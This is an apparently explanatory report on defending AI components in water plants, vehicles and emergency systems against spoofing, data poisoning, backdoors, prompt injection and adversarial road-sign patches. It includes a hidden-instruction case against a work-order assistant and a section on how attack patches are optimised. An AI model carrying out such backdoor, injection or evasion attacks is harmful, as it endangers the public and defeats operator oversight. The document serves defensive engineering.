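# Securing AI Components in Critical Infrastructure and Public-Safety Systems

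## Where AI sits in infrastructure and public-safety systems, and how it can be attacked

Critical infrastructure means the systems that a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, water, transport and communications. Much of it runs on operational technology (OT), the programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical processes, such as the operation of pumps, circuit breakers and traffic signals. Operators are now adding AI components to OT and to public-safety systems such as security cameras and emergency call centres. An AI component is a learned model, with the software that runs it, inside a larger system that acts on the physical world or directs people who do. A learned model gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Securing an AI component means preventing an attacker from deceiving or altering it, and limiting the physical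 harm if the attacker succeeds.

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue that US infrastructure is coming to rely on AI faster than its owners are learning to manage the risks. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats that they still struggle with. They think the stakes are higher this time, because a faulty model at a bank might send a customer a needless fraud alert, while a faulty control system at a water utility might leave customers without water. AI also depends on infrastructure, since its data centres need power, water and telecommunications. They expect AI to displace staff, which would leave fewer people able to step in when something goes wrong. They urge action now because models will be expensive to remove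 or fix once operators have built them deep into their plants.

It is hard to say how far this reliance has already gone. RAND's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure*, a project with the UK AI Security Institute, lists predictive maintenance, demand forecasting and operational decisions among the current uses in energy and water. It also reports that policymakers know little about where operators have deployed AI or how much they depend on it. The growing reliance described in the Carnegie paper is therefore plausible, but nobody has a good measure of how fast it is growing. There is less doubt that attackers are interested in infrastructure. ExecutiveGov, a news site covering the US government, reported in October 2026 on a National Security Agency warning that attackers now go beyond spying on infrastructure and try to disrupt or destroy it.

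### From the pump to the office

Engineers commonly describe an OT site with the Purdue model, a layered map of a plant's devices and networks with the physical process at the bottom and the corporate office at the top. In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the main civilian cybersecurity agency of the United States and its Australian counterpart, published guidance on AI in OT with seven partner agencies. The guidance gives examples of AI uses at each level. The last column of the table below adds examples for a small water plant.

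| Level | What sits there | Example AI use | In a water plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Supplying the data that trains predictive models or reveals deviations | Chlorine pump, flow meter, water-quality probes |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state | The controller that sets the pump's speed |
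| 2: local supervision | Supervisory control systems and operators' screens | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators | The control-room display for disinfection |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Data archives ("historians") and site management systems | Predicting maintenance needs; recommending actions to operators | Years of stored readings, and the server that works out doses |
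| 4 and 5: business networks | Ordinary corporate computing | Language models and agents that streamline work; joint analysis of OT and office data for threats | Purchasing, planning, and an assistant that drafts work orders |

The agencies describe these uses as "established and potential", so some uses in the table may not be in place yet. Predictive models, which turn readings into a forecast or a classification, typically belong to levels 0 to 3. Language models typically stay at levels 4 and 5 and work on data exported from the plant. This division is mostly a convention. Equipment vendors increasingly build AI into the devices themselves, and some of those devices need an internet connection to work. An operator can therefore acquire an AI component by replacing an old controller, without deciding to adopt AI.

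A model's level on the map affects how much time people have to catch a problem. When a model at level 3 recommends replacing a bearing, a maintenance planner has days to disagree. CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that when a model directly influences control, a problem can escalate before the operators notice it, which is one reason they want a human in the loop for active control.

The Purdue model fits public-safety AI less well because these systems don't operate within an industrial plant. A self-driving car contains the whole system in one vehicle. Models use data from cameras and other sensors to identify lanes, signs and pedestrians, and software turns the results into steering and braking within a fraction of a second. In weapon detection, a vision model examines camera images from places such as schools and sends an alert when it rates an object as a likely gun. A guard or police officer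 then decides what to do. In emergency call handling, models transcribe and translate what callers say, suggest a category or priority to the call-taker, and may answer non-urgent lines themselves.

Weapon detectors and call-handling models can have physical consequences even though they do not move any machinery, because they can lead an armed officer to arrive expecting a gunman. They are also more exposed than a pump controller. An attacker has to reach a probe or a network to feed a false reading to a model in a water plant, but anyone can put an object in front of a street camera or dial an emergency number.

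### Spoofing and compromise

Take a water plant in which a model sets the chlorine dose. The plant is invented but the chemistry is ordinary. Chlorine kills germs, and organic matter and other substances in the raw water use some of it up; water engineers call the amount used up the demand. Whatever is left over, the residual, protects the water in the pipes on its way to the tap. The dose therefore has to cover both:

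dose = demand + target residual

If the demand is 1.5 milligrams per litre and the target residual (the chlorine left over) is 1.0, the right dose is 2.5. A plant that treats 10 million litres a day would need 25 kilograms of chlorine daily. Laboratory tests of the demand take time, so the model estimates it from quick readings such as temperature, acidity, cloudiness and the water's absorption of ultraviolet light, which rises with organic matter. The model was trained on the plant's own records. It passes the dose to the controller, which drives the pump. An analyser further along measures the residual. A simple, separate device called an interlock stops the process if the chlorine in the water exceeds a fixed limit.

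Spoofing means feeding a component false inputs so that it errs while its code and model stay unaltered. Suppose an attacker makes the readings look like those of a cleaner river. The model estimates the demand at 0.5 and sets a dose of 1.5. The real water uses up all 1.5, so no chlorine is left to protect the pipes. The interlock does not react because its limit guards only against too much chlorine. The residual analyser would show the problem unless the attacker has falsified that reading as well.

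Compromise means altering or taking over the model, its training data, its software or the machine it runs on. In this case the dose is wrong even though the readings are accurate, perhaps because someone broke into the level 3 server and changed the stored model. The effect on the tap water may be exactly the same as in the spoofing case.

The two problems need different fixes, however. Restoring the model from a clean backup repairs a compromised model file but does not correct a false reading. A second ultraviolet sensor can expose a false reading, but if the model is compromised, the sensor would only confirm that the readings are correct. An operator who sees the residual fall has to find out which problem has occurred before knowing what to repair.

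### Evasion, poisoning, backdoors and prompt injection

The study of such attacks is called adversarial machine learning, and much of its vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition on 9 November, with comments open until 18 December. The draft keeps this classification, concentrates on agents (software that acts on its own towards a goal) and adds an index of attacks on them. It uses the term "SI systems" because US agencies have written "super intelligence" for AI since an executive order of 29 September 2026.

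In an evasion attack, the attacker modifies an input to a trained model already in use so that the model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns images, where a change too small for a person to notice can change the model's answer. The best-known physical demonstrations used printed spectacle frames and stickers on road signs. In the water plant, evasion is the false-river case described above, which is a form of spoofing.

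An attacker who manipulates a plant's readings has less freedom than one who edits a picture, because temperature, cloudiness and ultraviolet absorption have to be consistent with each other. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies of network-security models that found a similar limit, where attack methods from domains such as images produced inputs that could not exist in real traffic. This is encouraging for defenders of plants, but only by analogy. Attackers also don't always need sophisticated methods. In a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, researchers found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

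Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wishes. Suppose the plant retrains its dosing model every spring on the past year's records. Someone with access to the archive edits those records so that murky water seems to have needed little chlorine, and the new model learns the false relationship. The dose is then too low whenever the river is murky, even though every sensor works and the software is intact. This compromise can take place months before anyone drinks the water. Vassilev and colleagues also describe model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters directly, for instance by supplying a tampered model.

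A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A dosing model with a backdoor would set correct doses throughout its acceptance tests and underdose only when a rare combination of readings came up. According to the NIST taxonomy, backdoor attacks are the only kind in the literature that require control over both the training data and the later inputs. This makes them harder to carry out, but ordinary testing is also unlikely to find them because testers have no reason to try the trigger.

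An attacker can poison a model by tampering with a small amount of its training data. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* describes joint work by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, which found that 250 tampered documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a large language model. The number did not grow with the size of the model, even though larger models had learned from far more clean text. A dosing model that learns from one plant's readings is very different, so the figure of 250 does not apply to it directly. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that a few bad records will be harmless in a large archive.

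Prompt injection is text placed in a language model's input that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its operator. The dosing model accepts only numbers, so this attack cannot affect it. The assistant at level 4 is vulnerable, however, because it reads suppliers' documents and maintenance reports before it drafts work orders. A sentence hidden in one of those documents might lead it to postpone the calibration of a probe. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to applications joining untrusted text to trusted instructions in a single input, and they call the attack indirect when the attacker plants the text in something the model will read.

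Prompt injection counts as spoofing because it leaves the model itself unaltered. But if the assistant has permission to change files or settings, a spoofed assistant can compromise other components, so spoofing and compromise are no longer clearly separate. This matters more as an agent's permissions increase.

Besides attacks that make a model's output wrong, the NIST taxonomy covers attacks on availability, which keep the model from giving timely answers, and attacks on privacy, which extract information about the model or its training data. If the plant's model becomes unavailable, staff have to set the dose by hand, and they may be out of practice. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that operational data pooled for AI, if stolen, can help attackers plan a more precisely targeted physical attack.

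The evidence for defences against all of these attacks is weaker than a safety engineer would like. Some cryptographic methods have a formal proof of security under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues note that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proof, and that developers have adopted many defences because they seem to work in practice. A new attack can defeat such defences.

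### Three older regimes and what they take for granted

Water plants had safety rules long before they used machine-learning models. Those rules fall into three regimes, and all three apply to any AI component added to a plant.

Certification approves a fixed design. It is part of functional safety, which covers the safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. The general international standard for functional safety is IEC 61508. Engineers list the hazards, specify what each safety function must do and how reliably, then build the system and test it against that specification. An assessor then examines the evidence. For the interlock, a requirement might be to stop the pump within ten seconds if chlorine exceeds 4 milligrams per litre, which anyone can test. If the engineers later change the design, they have to work out which evidence still holds. CISA and ASD's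 ACSC caution that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that OT requires, and that existing international technical standards for AI are mostly designed for office computing.

To patch software, the vendor traces a flaw to particular lines of code, corrects them and issues a new version, which the operator then installs. In OT, installation is often the slow step, because the operator may have to test the patch on spare equipment and then wait for a planned shutdown. That delay is getting more dangerous. RAND's *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026) describes an acute risk from ageing software as AI shortens the time attackers need, although it adds that defenders can use the same tools to find flaws first.

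Lifecycle rules for equipment that owners keep for decades cover commissioning, periodic inspection, spare parts, the end of vendor support and removal. They are written for devices that work the same way from year to year, apart from wear, which follows a rough schedule. Much of the equipment now in service is old enough that adding AI to it is difficult. CISA and ASD's ACSC mention missing standard data formats and limited computing capacity. NIST has begun to revise its guide to OT security, and *NIST Seeks Public Comments on OT Cybersecurity Guide Update* (Jamison, 2026) lists AI and machine learning among the technologies the revision would cover.

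These regimes have different purposes, but they all assume that a written specification exists, that engineers can trace a fault to its cause, that the approved version doesn't change, and that no attacker chooses how the system fails. Conventional systems never met these assumptions perfectly. Large programs have vague specifications too, and patching exists partly because attackers exploit bugs. Still, the assumptions held well enough to base rules on. The dosing model meets all four less well than conventional systems do.

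The plant has a target for the residual and an archive of examples, but no written specification of what the model should do for each possible state of the river. The rule that connects readings to dose exists only as numbers inside the model. A tester can measure how often the model errs on past data but has no line-by-line requirements to check it against.

When the model sets a wrong dose, there may be no faulty line of code to find. The error comes from many parameters acting together, and an engineer may not be able to tell whether it is an ordinary mistake or the effect of poisoned records. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes a NIST report, based on a workshop with more than 400 participants, in which the agency acknowledges that incident-response procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI.

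The model's version also changes, because retraining in spring produces a different model from the one that passed its tests. Leaving the model alone does not solve this, because the river changes. A new farm upstream or a run of dry summers can make the water unlike anything in the training data, so the model's doses get worse even though its file is identical to the approved one. Engineers call this loss of accuracy drift.

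The assumption about opponents matters most in safety calculations. Suppose each of two probes gives a dangerously wrong reading on one day in a thousand. If they fail independently, both will be wrong on the same day about once in a million days, and a plant can reasonably rely on the pair. That figure no longer applies if an attacker can falsify both probes at once. Adding a second model from another supplier may not restore independence because, as Vassilev and colleagues describe, an input designed to fool one model can also fool another that the attacker has never seen.

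## Deciding what the AI may control

Nobody can fully specify a learned model or trace all its errors, but an operator can limit how much harm it can do. Before any work on the model itself, the operator lists every AI component, writes down the worst physical result of a wrong output from each, and decides how much authority each one gets. The operator then chooses a fallback, the non-AI or manual mode to which the plant reverts when staff cannot trust the component. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise on most of these steps in their joint guidance of December 2025. The advice is voluntary, and the agencies offer little evidence on how well the measures work.

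### Finding the components and ranking them

CISA and ASD's ACSC tell owners to inventory their AI components and anything that relies on them. Purchase records will miss models that vendors have built into other equipment, so the agencies want contracts that require vendors to disclose AI features, supply a bill of materials and state where the models run. They also ask for a less familiar term that requires vendors to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, not only security flaws. Another less familiar term would give operators control over switching AI features off.

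These terms help with the next purchase. When a controller is already installed, the operator has less leverage and may have to look for indirect signs, such as repeated contact between the device and its vendor's servers.

For the invented water plant, the finished list might look like this.

| Component | How it arrived | Worst physical result | Authority | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing model | The plant's own project | Far too much or too little chlorine at the tap | Acts within limits | Fixed dose per litre, based on the latest laboratory test |
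| Fault detector in a pump controller | Came with a replacement part | Stops a healthy pump, so untreated water leaves the plant | Advises; automatic stop switched off | Ordinary pump alarms |
| Maintenance predictor | Bought as a service | Misses a worn pump, which then fails | Advises | Servicing by the calendar |
| Assistant that drafts work orders | Part of the office software | Postpones calibration of the chlorine analyser, so later errors go unseen | Drafts only; no access to plant controls | Staff write the orders |

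The assistant ranks higher than its place on the office network would suggest, because its mistakes can disable the instrument used to detect everyone else's mistakes.

Operators can easily write down the wrong "worst result". The joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC includes a fictional model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and the risk it lists is that staff might replace equipment too early. But the model could also miss a failing generator and leave a site without power, and an attacker would prefer to cause that error.

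The agencies define risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad it would be. Weighting by likelihood makes sense for wear and random faults but works badly for attacks, because an attacker chooses the target, and the most attractive one may be a component that has never failed. Ranking components by their worst possible result is safer, with likelihood used only to separate those whose worst results are similar.

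### Choosing the level of authority

An AI component advises when a person has to act on its output. It acts within limits when its output takes effect directly but separate equipment keeps the output, or its effect, inside fixed bounds. It acts freely when only the capacity of the machinery restrains it. CISA and ASD's ACSC distinguish only between passive and active systems, and they want a human in the loop for active ones. They suggest sending a passive system's recommendations through the plant's existing procedure for reviewing changes. They also want operators to ask, before adopting AI, whether an established technology would do the job. For example, a plant that draws steady groundwater may not need a dosing model.

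Limits can reduce harm even if nobody notices the attack. Suppose the right dose this season has stayed between 2.0 and 3.5 milligrams per litre, and engineers set the pump controller to keep the dose within that range. The false-river attack cut the dose to 1.5, and the water used up all of it. With the limit, the controller gives 2.0, leaving a residual of 0.5, which is half the target but still offers some protection. An attack that raises the dose cannot push it above 3.5, which leaves a residual of 2.0, well under the interlock's limit of 4.

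The limit can keep the dose too low when the river really does change. If a flood raises the demand to 3.0, the right dose is 4.0, but the controller holds it at 3.5 until a person widens the range. The limit also has to be in the controller, because an attacker who takes over the server that runs the model could change both the model and any limit stored there.

The agencies are firmest about language models. CISA and ASD's ACSC conclude that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments. They consider language models unreliable because they can produce plausible but false answers. Models have improved quickly since December 2025, which weakens that argument. Prompt injection is a separate reason for caution because it can mislead even an accurate model. The rule also covers decisions that seem administrative. Postponing the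 calibration of a chlorine analyser, for example, is a safety decision, so the assistant should not be able to make it.

### Designing the fallback

CISA and ASD's ACSC ask operators to keep a way to return every process that uses AI to traditional automation or manual control. They want operators to set thresholds for making that switch, such as a minimum level of AI performance. They also want existing safety procedures to cover the new ways in which the AI can fail and to explain how to bypass or replace it.

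Shutting a system off can be unsafe. Stopping the dosing pump removes the danger of too much chlorine, but unchlorinated water soon enters the pipes. The fallback in the table therefore keeps the pump running at a fixed dose per litre. This will waste some chlorine when the river is clean, and staff will have to adjust the dose after each laboratory test. The plant should be able to run this way for days, because an attacker who cannot poison anyone may still try to force it into its fallback and keep it there. Staff also need to practise running it this way.

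NIST plans to give more detailed advice in a profile for critical infrastructure, a version of its voluntary AI risk framework fitted to that field. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note, announced the profile in April 2026. It lists four stringent requirements of the field: deterministic behaviour (the same input always gives the same output), explainability, graceful degradation (losing functions gradually instead of collapsing) and fail-safe operation. It also stresses resistance to attack at every stage of the component's life.

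Some of the note's examples give AI more authority than the joint guidance would readily allow. They include agents that respond to cyberattacks autonomously behind tested guardrails, and robots and vehicles with redundant safety systems and deterministic fail-safe controllers. Another example, a plant-monitoring system, checks for conditions outside those in which engineers verified it, and this check would suit the dosing model. But the note contains no thresholds and does not explain how to choose a level of authority. Determinism also does not guarantee correctness, since a dosing model that nobody retrains can give the same wrong answer every time it receives the same readings.

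NIST does not seem to have published a draft of the profile by early December 2026. On its programme page, last updated on 30 September, NIST invited comments on a framework for evaluating AI systems but did not mention a draft profile. NIST also says on the page for its *AI Risk Management Framework* that it is revising that framework, so the profile may have to follow the revised version. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), a draft open for comment until 30 November, is a separate publication.

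### Interlocks and shared sensors

Suppose the plant has no dose limits and relies on its interlock alone. The model sets a dangerously high dose 0.5 times a year, that is, once every two years. The interlock fails to act once in every 100 times that the plant needs it. Then:

harm per year = dangerous doses per year × chance that the interlock fails = 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005

That is once in 200 years. Reaching this figure did not require improving the model or even understanding it, so a cheap, simple device can be worth more than a lot of work on the AI.

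As with a pair of probes, the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose that, to save money, the plant connects the model and the interlock to the same chlorine analyser. An attacker makes the analyser show 0.2 when the true figure is far higher. The model raises the dose, and the interlock does nothing because it receives the same false reading. The interlock now gives no protection, so the rate of harm returns to 0.5 a year. That figure covers only the model's ordinary errors, and an attacker can cause overdoses more often.

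Occasional control of the sensor is enough to spoil the calculation. Say there is a 1% chance that someone is falsifying the analyser when a dangerous dose occurs. The interlock then fails in all of those cases and in 1% of the rest:

0.5 × (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.01

Harm now comes about once in 100 years, so a 1% chance of attack has halved the interval.

A second copy of the same equipment can fail in the same way as the first. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on autonomous vehicles, notes that duplicated computing remains vulnerable to the correlated and design-level faults common in learned components. Using different algorithms or kinds of sensor reduces shared failures but does not eliminate them. At the plant, the interlock should have its own analyser, preferably one that works on a different principle, with its own wiring and no network connection. Maintenance can still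 link the two analysers. If a technician calibrates both from the same laptop, an attacker who controls the laptop controls both. The inventory should therefore record everything that each interlock shares with the AI, including the people and tools that service it.

This interlock also protects only against doses that are too high. Doses that are too low still reach the pipes as often as the model produces them. Guarding against them would require a second device that starts a backup pump instead of stopping the main one.

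### Runtime assurance

Aircraft and many industrial processes cannot simply stop when something goes wrong. For such cases, runtime assurance lets the AI keep control as long as that is safe and has a simpler controller take over when it is not. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a primary controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, that proposes an action, and a monitor that checks the action and the state of the system. If the action is safe, it passes through unchanged. Otherwise a backup controller replaces or modifies it. In some designs the backup then keeps control until a set release condition holds, while in others the primary controller resumes control as soon as the system is back in a safe state.

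The difficult part is choosing when to switch. A system can be within its limits and already beyond rescue. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but no braking will save it. For a car with speed *v*, distance *d* to the wall and maximum braking *a*, a collision is still avoidable only if

*v*² ≤ 2*ad*

A car travelling at 100 miles per hour (about 45 metres per second) and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 125 metres to stop. If the monitor switches only at 100 metres, the car will crash even though the switch works correctly. A half-second delay in detecting the danger adds another 22 metres.

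The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller and a carefully engineered simple one run side by side. *Certified Control* (2021) describes its switching rule. Engineers work out the recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can always regain control without leaving the safe region. The system switches to the simple controller at the edge of the recovery region, before reaching the safety limit.

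The same reasoning gives a threshold for the water plant. Suppose that at full pump speed the chlorine level rises by 0.1 milligrams per litre each minute, and that it keeps rising at that rate for five minutes after the pump slows, because treated water is still on its way through the tank. The monitor must act by the time the level reaches 4.0 − 5 × 0.1 = 3.5 milligrams per litre. If the plant later fits a pump that raises the level twice as fast, the latest safe threshold becomes 3.0. A monitor still set to 3.5 would let the level reach 4.5, even though every part of it works as designed. Hobbs and colleagues note that a guarantee derived from a mathematical model fails when the real system departs far enough from the model.

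Engineers have to verify the monitor, the backup controller, the calculation of the recovery region and the mechanism that switches between controllers, but they don't have to verify the AI to the same standard. This is normally easier because those parts only have to be safe, not perform well. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers also don't need to repeat the work when they change the primary controller, which is a large advantage for a dosing model that changes every spring. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the primary controller, and they regard runtime assurance as an addition to that confidence.

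*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks made while the system runs can replace advance verification of the backup controller, so safety then depends on those checks. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding, although the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

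*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports a flight test of Guardrails, a system that blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre instead of switching abruptly between them. The blend ranges from 0, where the pilot has full control, to 1, where the backup does, and it rises as the aircraft nears the edge of the region from which the backup can still recover. The team installed Guardrails on a modified F-16 and flew 14 test scenarios over five flights, with limits on acceleration, altitude and position. The aircraft stayed within the limits every time, including when the pilot tried to break them.

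The pilot in these flights was human, so the test is indirect evidence about AI. It is still relevant because the method does not depend on where the commands come from, and a pilot trying to break the limits is a fair stand-in for a compromised model. However, fourteen scenarios are too few to establish a failure rate. The tests also covered hostile commands, not falsified altitude readings, which are a different problem because the monitor relies on them.

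The original Simplex design has a similar gap. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and only if the safety controller and the switching logic run correctly. An attacker who takes over a computer that runs all three can defeat this protection even if the mathematics behind it is correct. Runtime assurance can therefore contain a compromised AI component only if the monitor and backup run on separate hardware, with sensors that the attacker has not reached.

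### Human approval

Many operators prefer to have a person approve the AI's recommendations. CISA and ASD's ACSC favour this for critical operations, arguing that people supply context, catch errors and stay trained for emergencies. The protection this gives depends on how often the person has to approve something and how much time they have to decide.

Suppose the dosing model recommends a dose every hour and an operator approves each one, for a total of 8,760 approvals a year. If the model recommends a dangerous dose once every two years, the operator will see about 17,500 harmless recommendations for each dangerous one. Few people would still be reading carefully by then. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice and to overlook whatever the machine fails to flag. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn of such over-reliance, but they give no measurements of how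 often control-room staff approve a wrong recommendation.

Any figure for the operator's contribution is therefore an assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it. With the independent interlock in place, an operator who catches nine dangerous doses in ten would lengthen the interval between harmful events from 200 years to 2,000, while one who catches one in ten would lengthen it only to about 220. If the operator judges the dose from the same falsified analyser reading that the model used, the approval adds almost no protection. To address this, the agencies recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as separate sensors or their own senses. At the plant, staff could test a water sample by hand.

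Asking for approval less often also helps. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest using safety thresholds, alternative sensors or changes of state to decide when a person steps in. If the plant requires approval only when the model would change the dose by more than 0.5 milligrams per litre within an hour, there might be 50 requests a year, of which one in 100 would be dangerous, and an operator could take each one seriously. An attacker who knows the rule can change the dose in smaller steps, though, so the plant still needs its fixed limits. The agencies also encourage using tools that explain a model's output, but they consider it an open question whether these tools are good enough for OT.

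Even an alert operator needs time to notice, judge and act on an error. In the water plant, a wrong dose might reach the analyser in 10 minutes and the first customer in 40, which leaves the operator half an hour. That is enough if the old dose stays in force until someone answers. Other systems leave far less time. MeriTalk reports that participants at the NIST workshop on AI incidents warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond.

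A near-accident in May 2016 shows how little time a person can have to intervene. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 during a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed the student three times to recover. At about the time of the third call, an automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor was skilled and attentive and had understood the danger at once, but could not stop the descent in the time available.

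### The case for wider AI authority

That rescue is good evidence for giving machines more authority. Singletary and colleagues note that ground collisions are the leading cause of F-16 deaths, and that strong forces can leave a pilot unconscious or disoriented. If a human had been required to approve the pull-up, the student would have died. When a process moves faster than people can respond, human approval either fails or makes the system too slow to be useful.

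But the system that saved the student was a runtime assurance system with a predefined recovery manoeuvre, and its primary controller was the human. The case therefore supports automation but does not show that the automation should be a learned model. To justify a learned model in a fast control loop, an operator also has to show that a simpler controller could not do the work. Simpler controllers are sometimes inadequate. Singletary and colleagues argue that conservative safety trips can stop an autonomous system from achieving its purpose, and no simple rule can recognise a pedestrian.

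The decision also depends on how often people make mistakes. Suppose that staff who set the chlorine by hand make a dangerous mistake twice a year, while the model makes one every two years. With the same independent interlock, harm would occur once in 50 years under manual dosing and once in 200 under the model. On those numbers, insisting on manual control would make the water less safe. But the comparison leaves out attackers and scale. Tired operators at 100 plants make different mistakes on different days, whereas if all those plants buy the same model, one backdoor or deceptive input may work at every plant on the same day.

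The argument for wider authority is strongest where engineers can state the safe limit as a number, measure it with a sensor the AI does not share, and hand over to a backup in time. Chlorine levels and altitude meet those conditions fairly well. A model that identifies guns for police officers does not, because the presence of a gun is not a quantity that a simple monitor can measure independently. The defence of such components has to begin with the camera's input.

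## Defending cameras and vehicles against deceptive signs and objects

Many cars use a front camera to detect road signs, then show the signs to the driver or obey them automatically. Anyone who can reach the roadside can try to deceive such a system without touching the car. Most research on this threat concerns adversarial patches, which are printed stickers or posters designed to make a vision model err. Newer systems that can read text are also vulnerable to plain words on a sign.

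### Why small changes move a model's answer

A vision model receives a picture as a long list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour in each pixel, and computes a score for every possible answer. For small changes to the picture, the score behaves roughly like a weighted sum, in which each number pushes the score slightly up or down. Suppose the list has 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.01, and an attacker changes every number by 0.01. If each change goes in the direction that favours the wrong answer, the effects add up:

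change in score = 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by only about 0.01. The designed change shifts it about 100 times as much, although a person would hardly notice either change.

Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, found a similar gap in a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text and answers in text. They changed each pixel by at most 16 steps on a 255-step brightness scale. Changes designed with full access to the model made it adopt the attacker's plan in up to 94% of cases, compared with under 3% for random noise. The same changes almost never worked on GPT-4o, to which they lacked full access.

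A sticker changes only a few of the pixels in an image, but it can change them a lot because the attacker can choose its colours freely. It also has to keep working as the car approaches. Attackers therefore test each candidate design on many simulated views, with different sizes, tilts and lighting, and keep the one that works best on average. This tends to remove details that help at only one distance.

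*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a physical test. The researchers attached two printed bars to a real 35 mph sign, covering about 19% of it, and photographed it from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres. Four common vision models identified the sign correctly in only 6 of 16 cases. After defensive training, they identified it correctly in 12 of 16. This is weak evidence because it comes from one sign at very short range. A car at 30 mph covers 4.58 metres in about a third of a second, so the test doesn't cover the distances that matter for braking. The researchers also have not tested the training against an attacker who designs the pattern using the defended model.

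### Tests on cars that people can buy

Attackers rarely have access to the model inside a car, so they usually design a pattern to fool a public model and hope it also fools the car's. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tests how often this works.

The researchers borrowed or rented four recent car models, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States, and did not disclose which result belonged to which car. They tested hiding patterns, which make a system miss a real sign. They reproduced the three methods from earlier papers that had worked on unfamiliar AI models in the physical world, and used each method to make one pattern against each of two public models. The targets were a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. Two cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs (one car did both),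 so there were five functions to test with six patterns each. The team drove past each of these 30 combinations three times at 5 mph, on an empty car-park roof on sunny afternoons.

The pattern had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations, an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The two successful patterns both defeated the stop-sign function of the same car, and did so in all three runs. None of the six patterns defeated that car's speed-limit function. The published success rates did not predict these results well. One of the two successes came from a method that had worked on unfamiliar models only 18.9% of the time, while the method with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car.

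Three runs per combination are too few to measure success rates precisely. At 95% confidence, a pattern that succeeds in all three runs could have a true success rate as low as 37%, and one that fails in all three could have a rate as high as 63%. Wang and colleagues doubt that more runs would change much, because the car had several chances to detect the sign in each run and the outcome never varied. They also estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four.

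### The memory of detected signs

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars store the signs they detect. To check, they showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. Ordinary object-tracking software keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but these cars kept it until they had passed the place where the sign had stood.

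This memory affects hiding patterns and false signs in opposite ways. A hiding pattern has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, because a single detection puts the sign in memory. A poster that imitates a sign has to work only once. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* at each of *m* independent moments, then:

chance of hiding a real sign = *p*^*m*

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*

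Suppose an attack on a car's camera succeeds or fails independently at each of ten moments. A hiding pattern must work at all ten, so one with a 90% chance at each works 0.9^10 = 35% of the time. A false sign has to work at least once, so one with a 10% chance at each works 1 − 0.9^10 = 65% of the time. Successive camera images resemble each other, so real moments are not fully independent. If the attack succeeded or failed at all ten together, the figures would be 90% and 10%. The real rates should therefore fall between 35% and 90% for the hiding pattern, and between 10% and 65% for the false sign.

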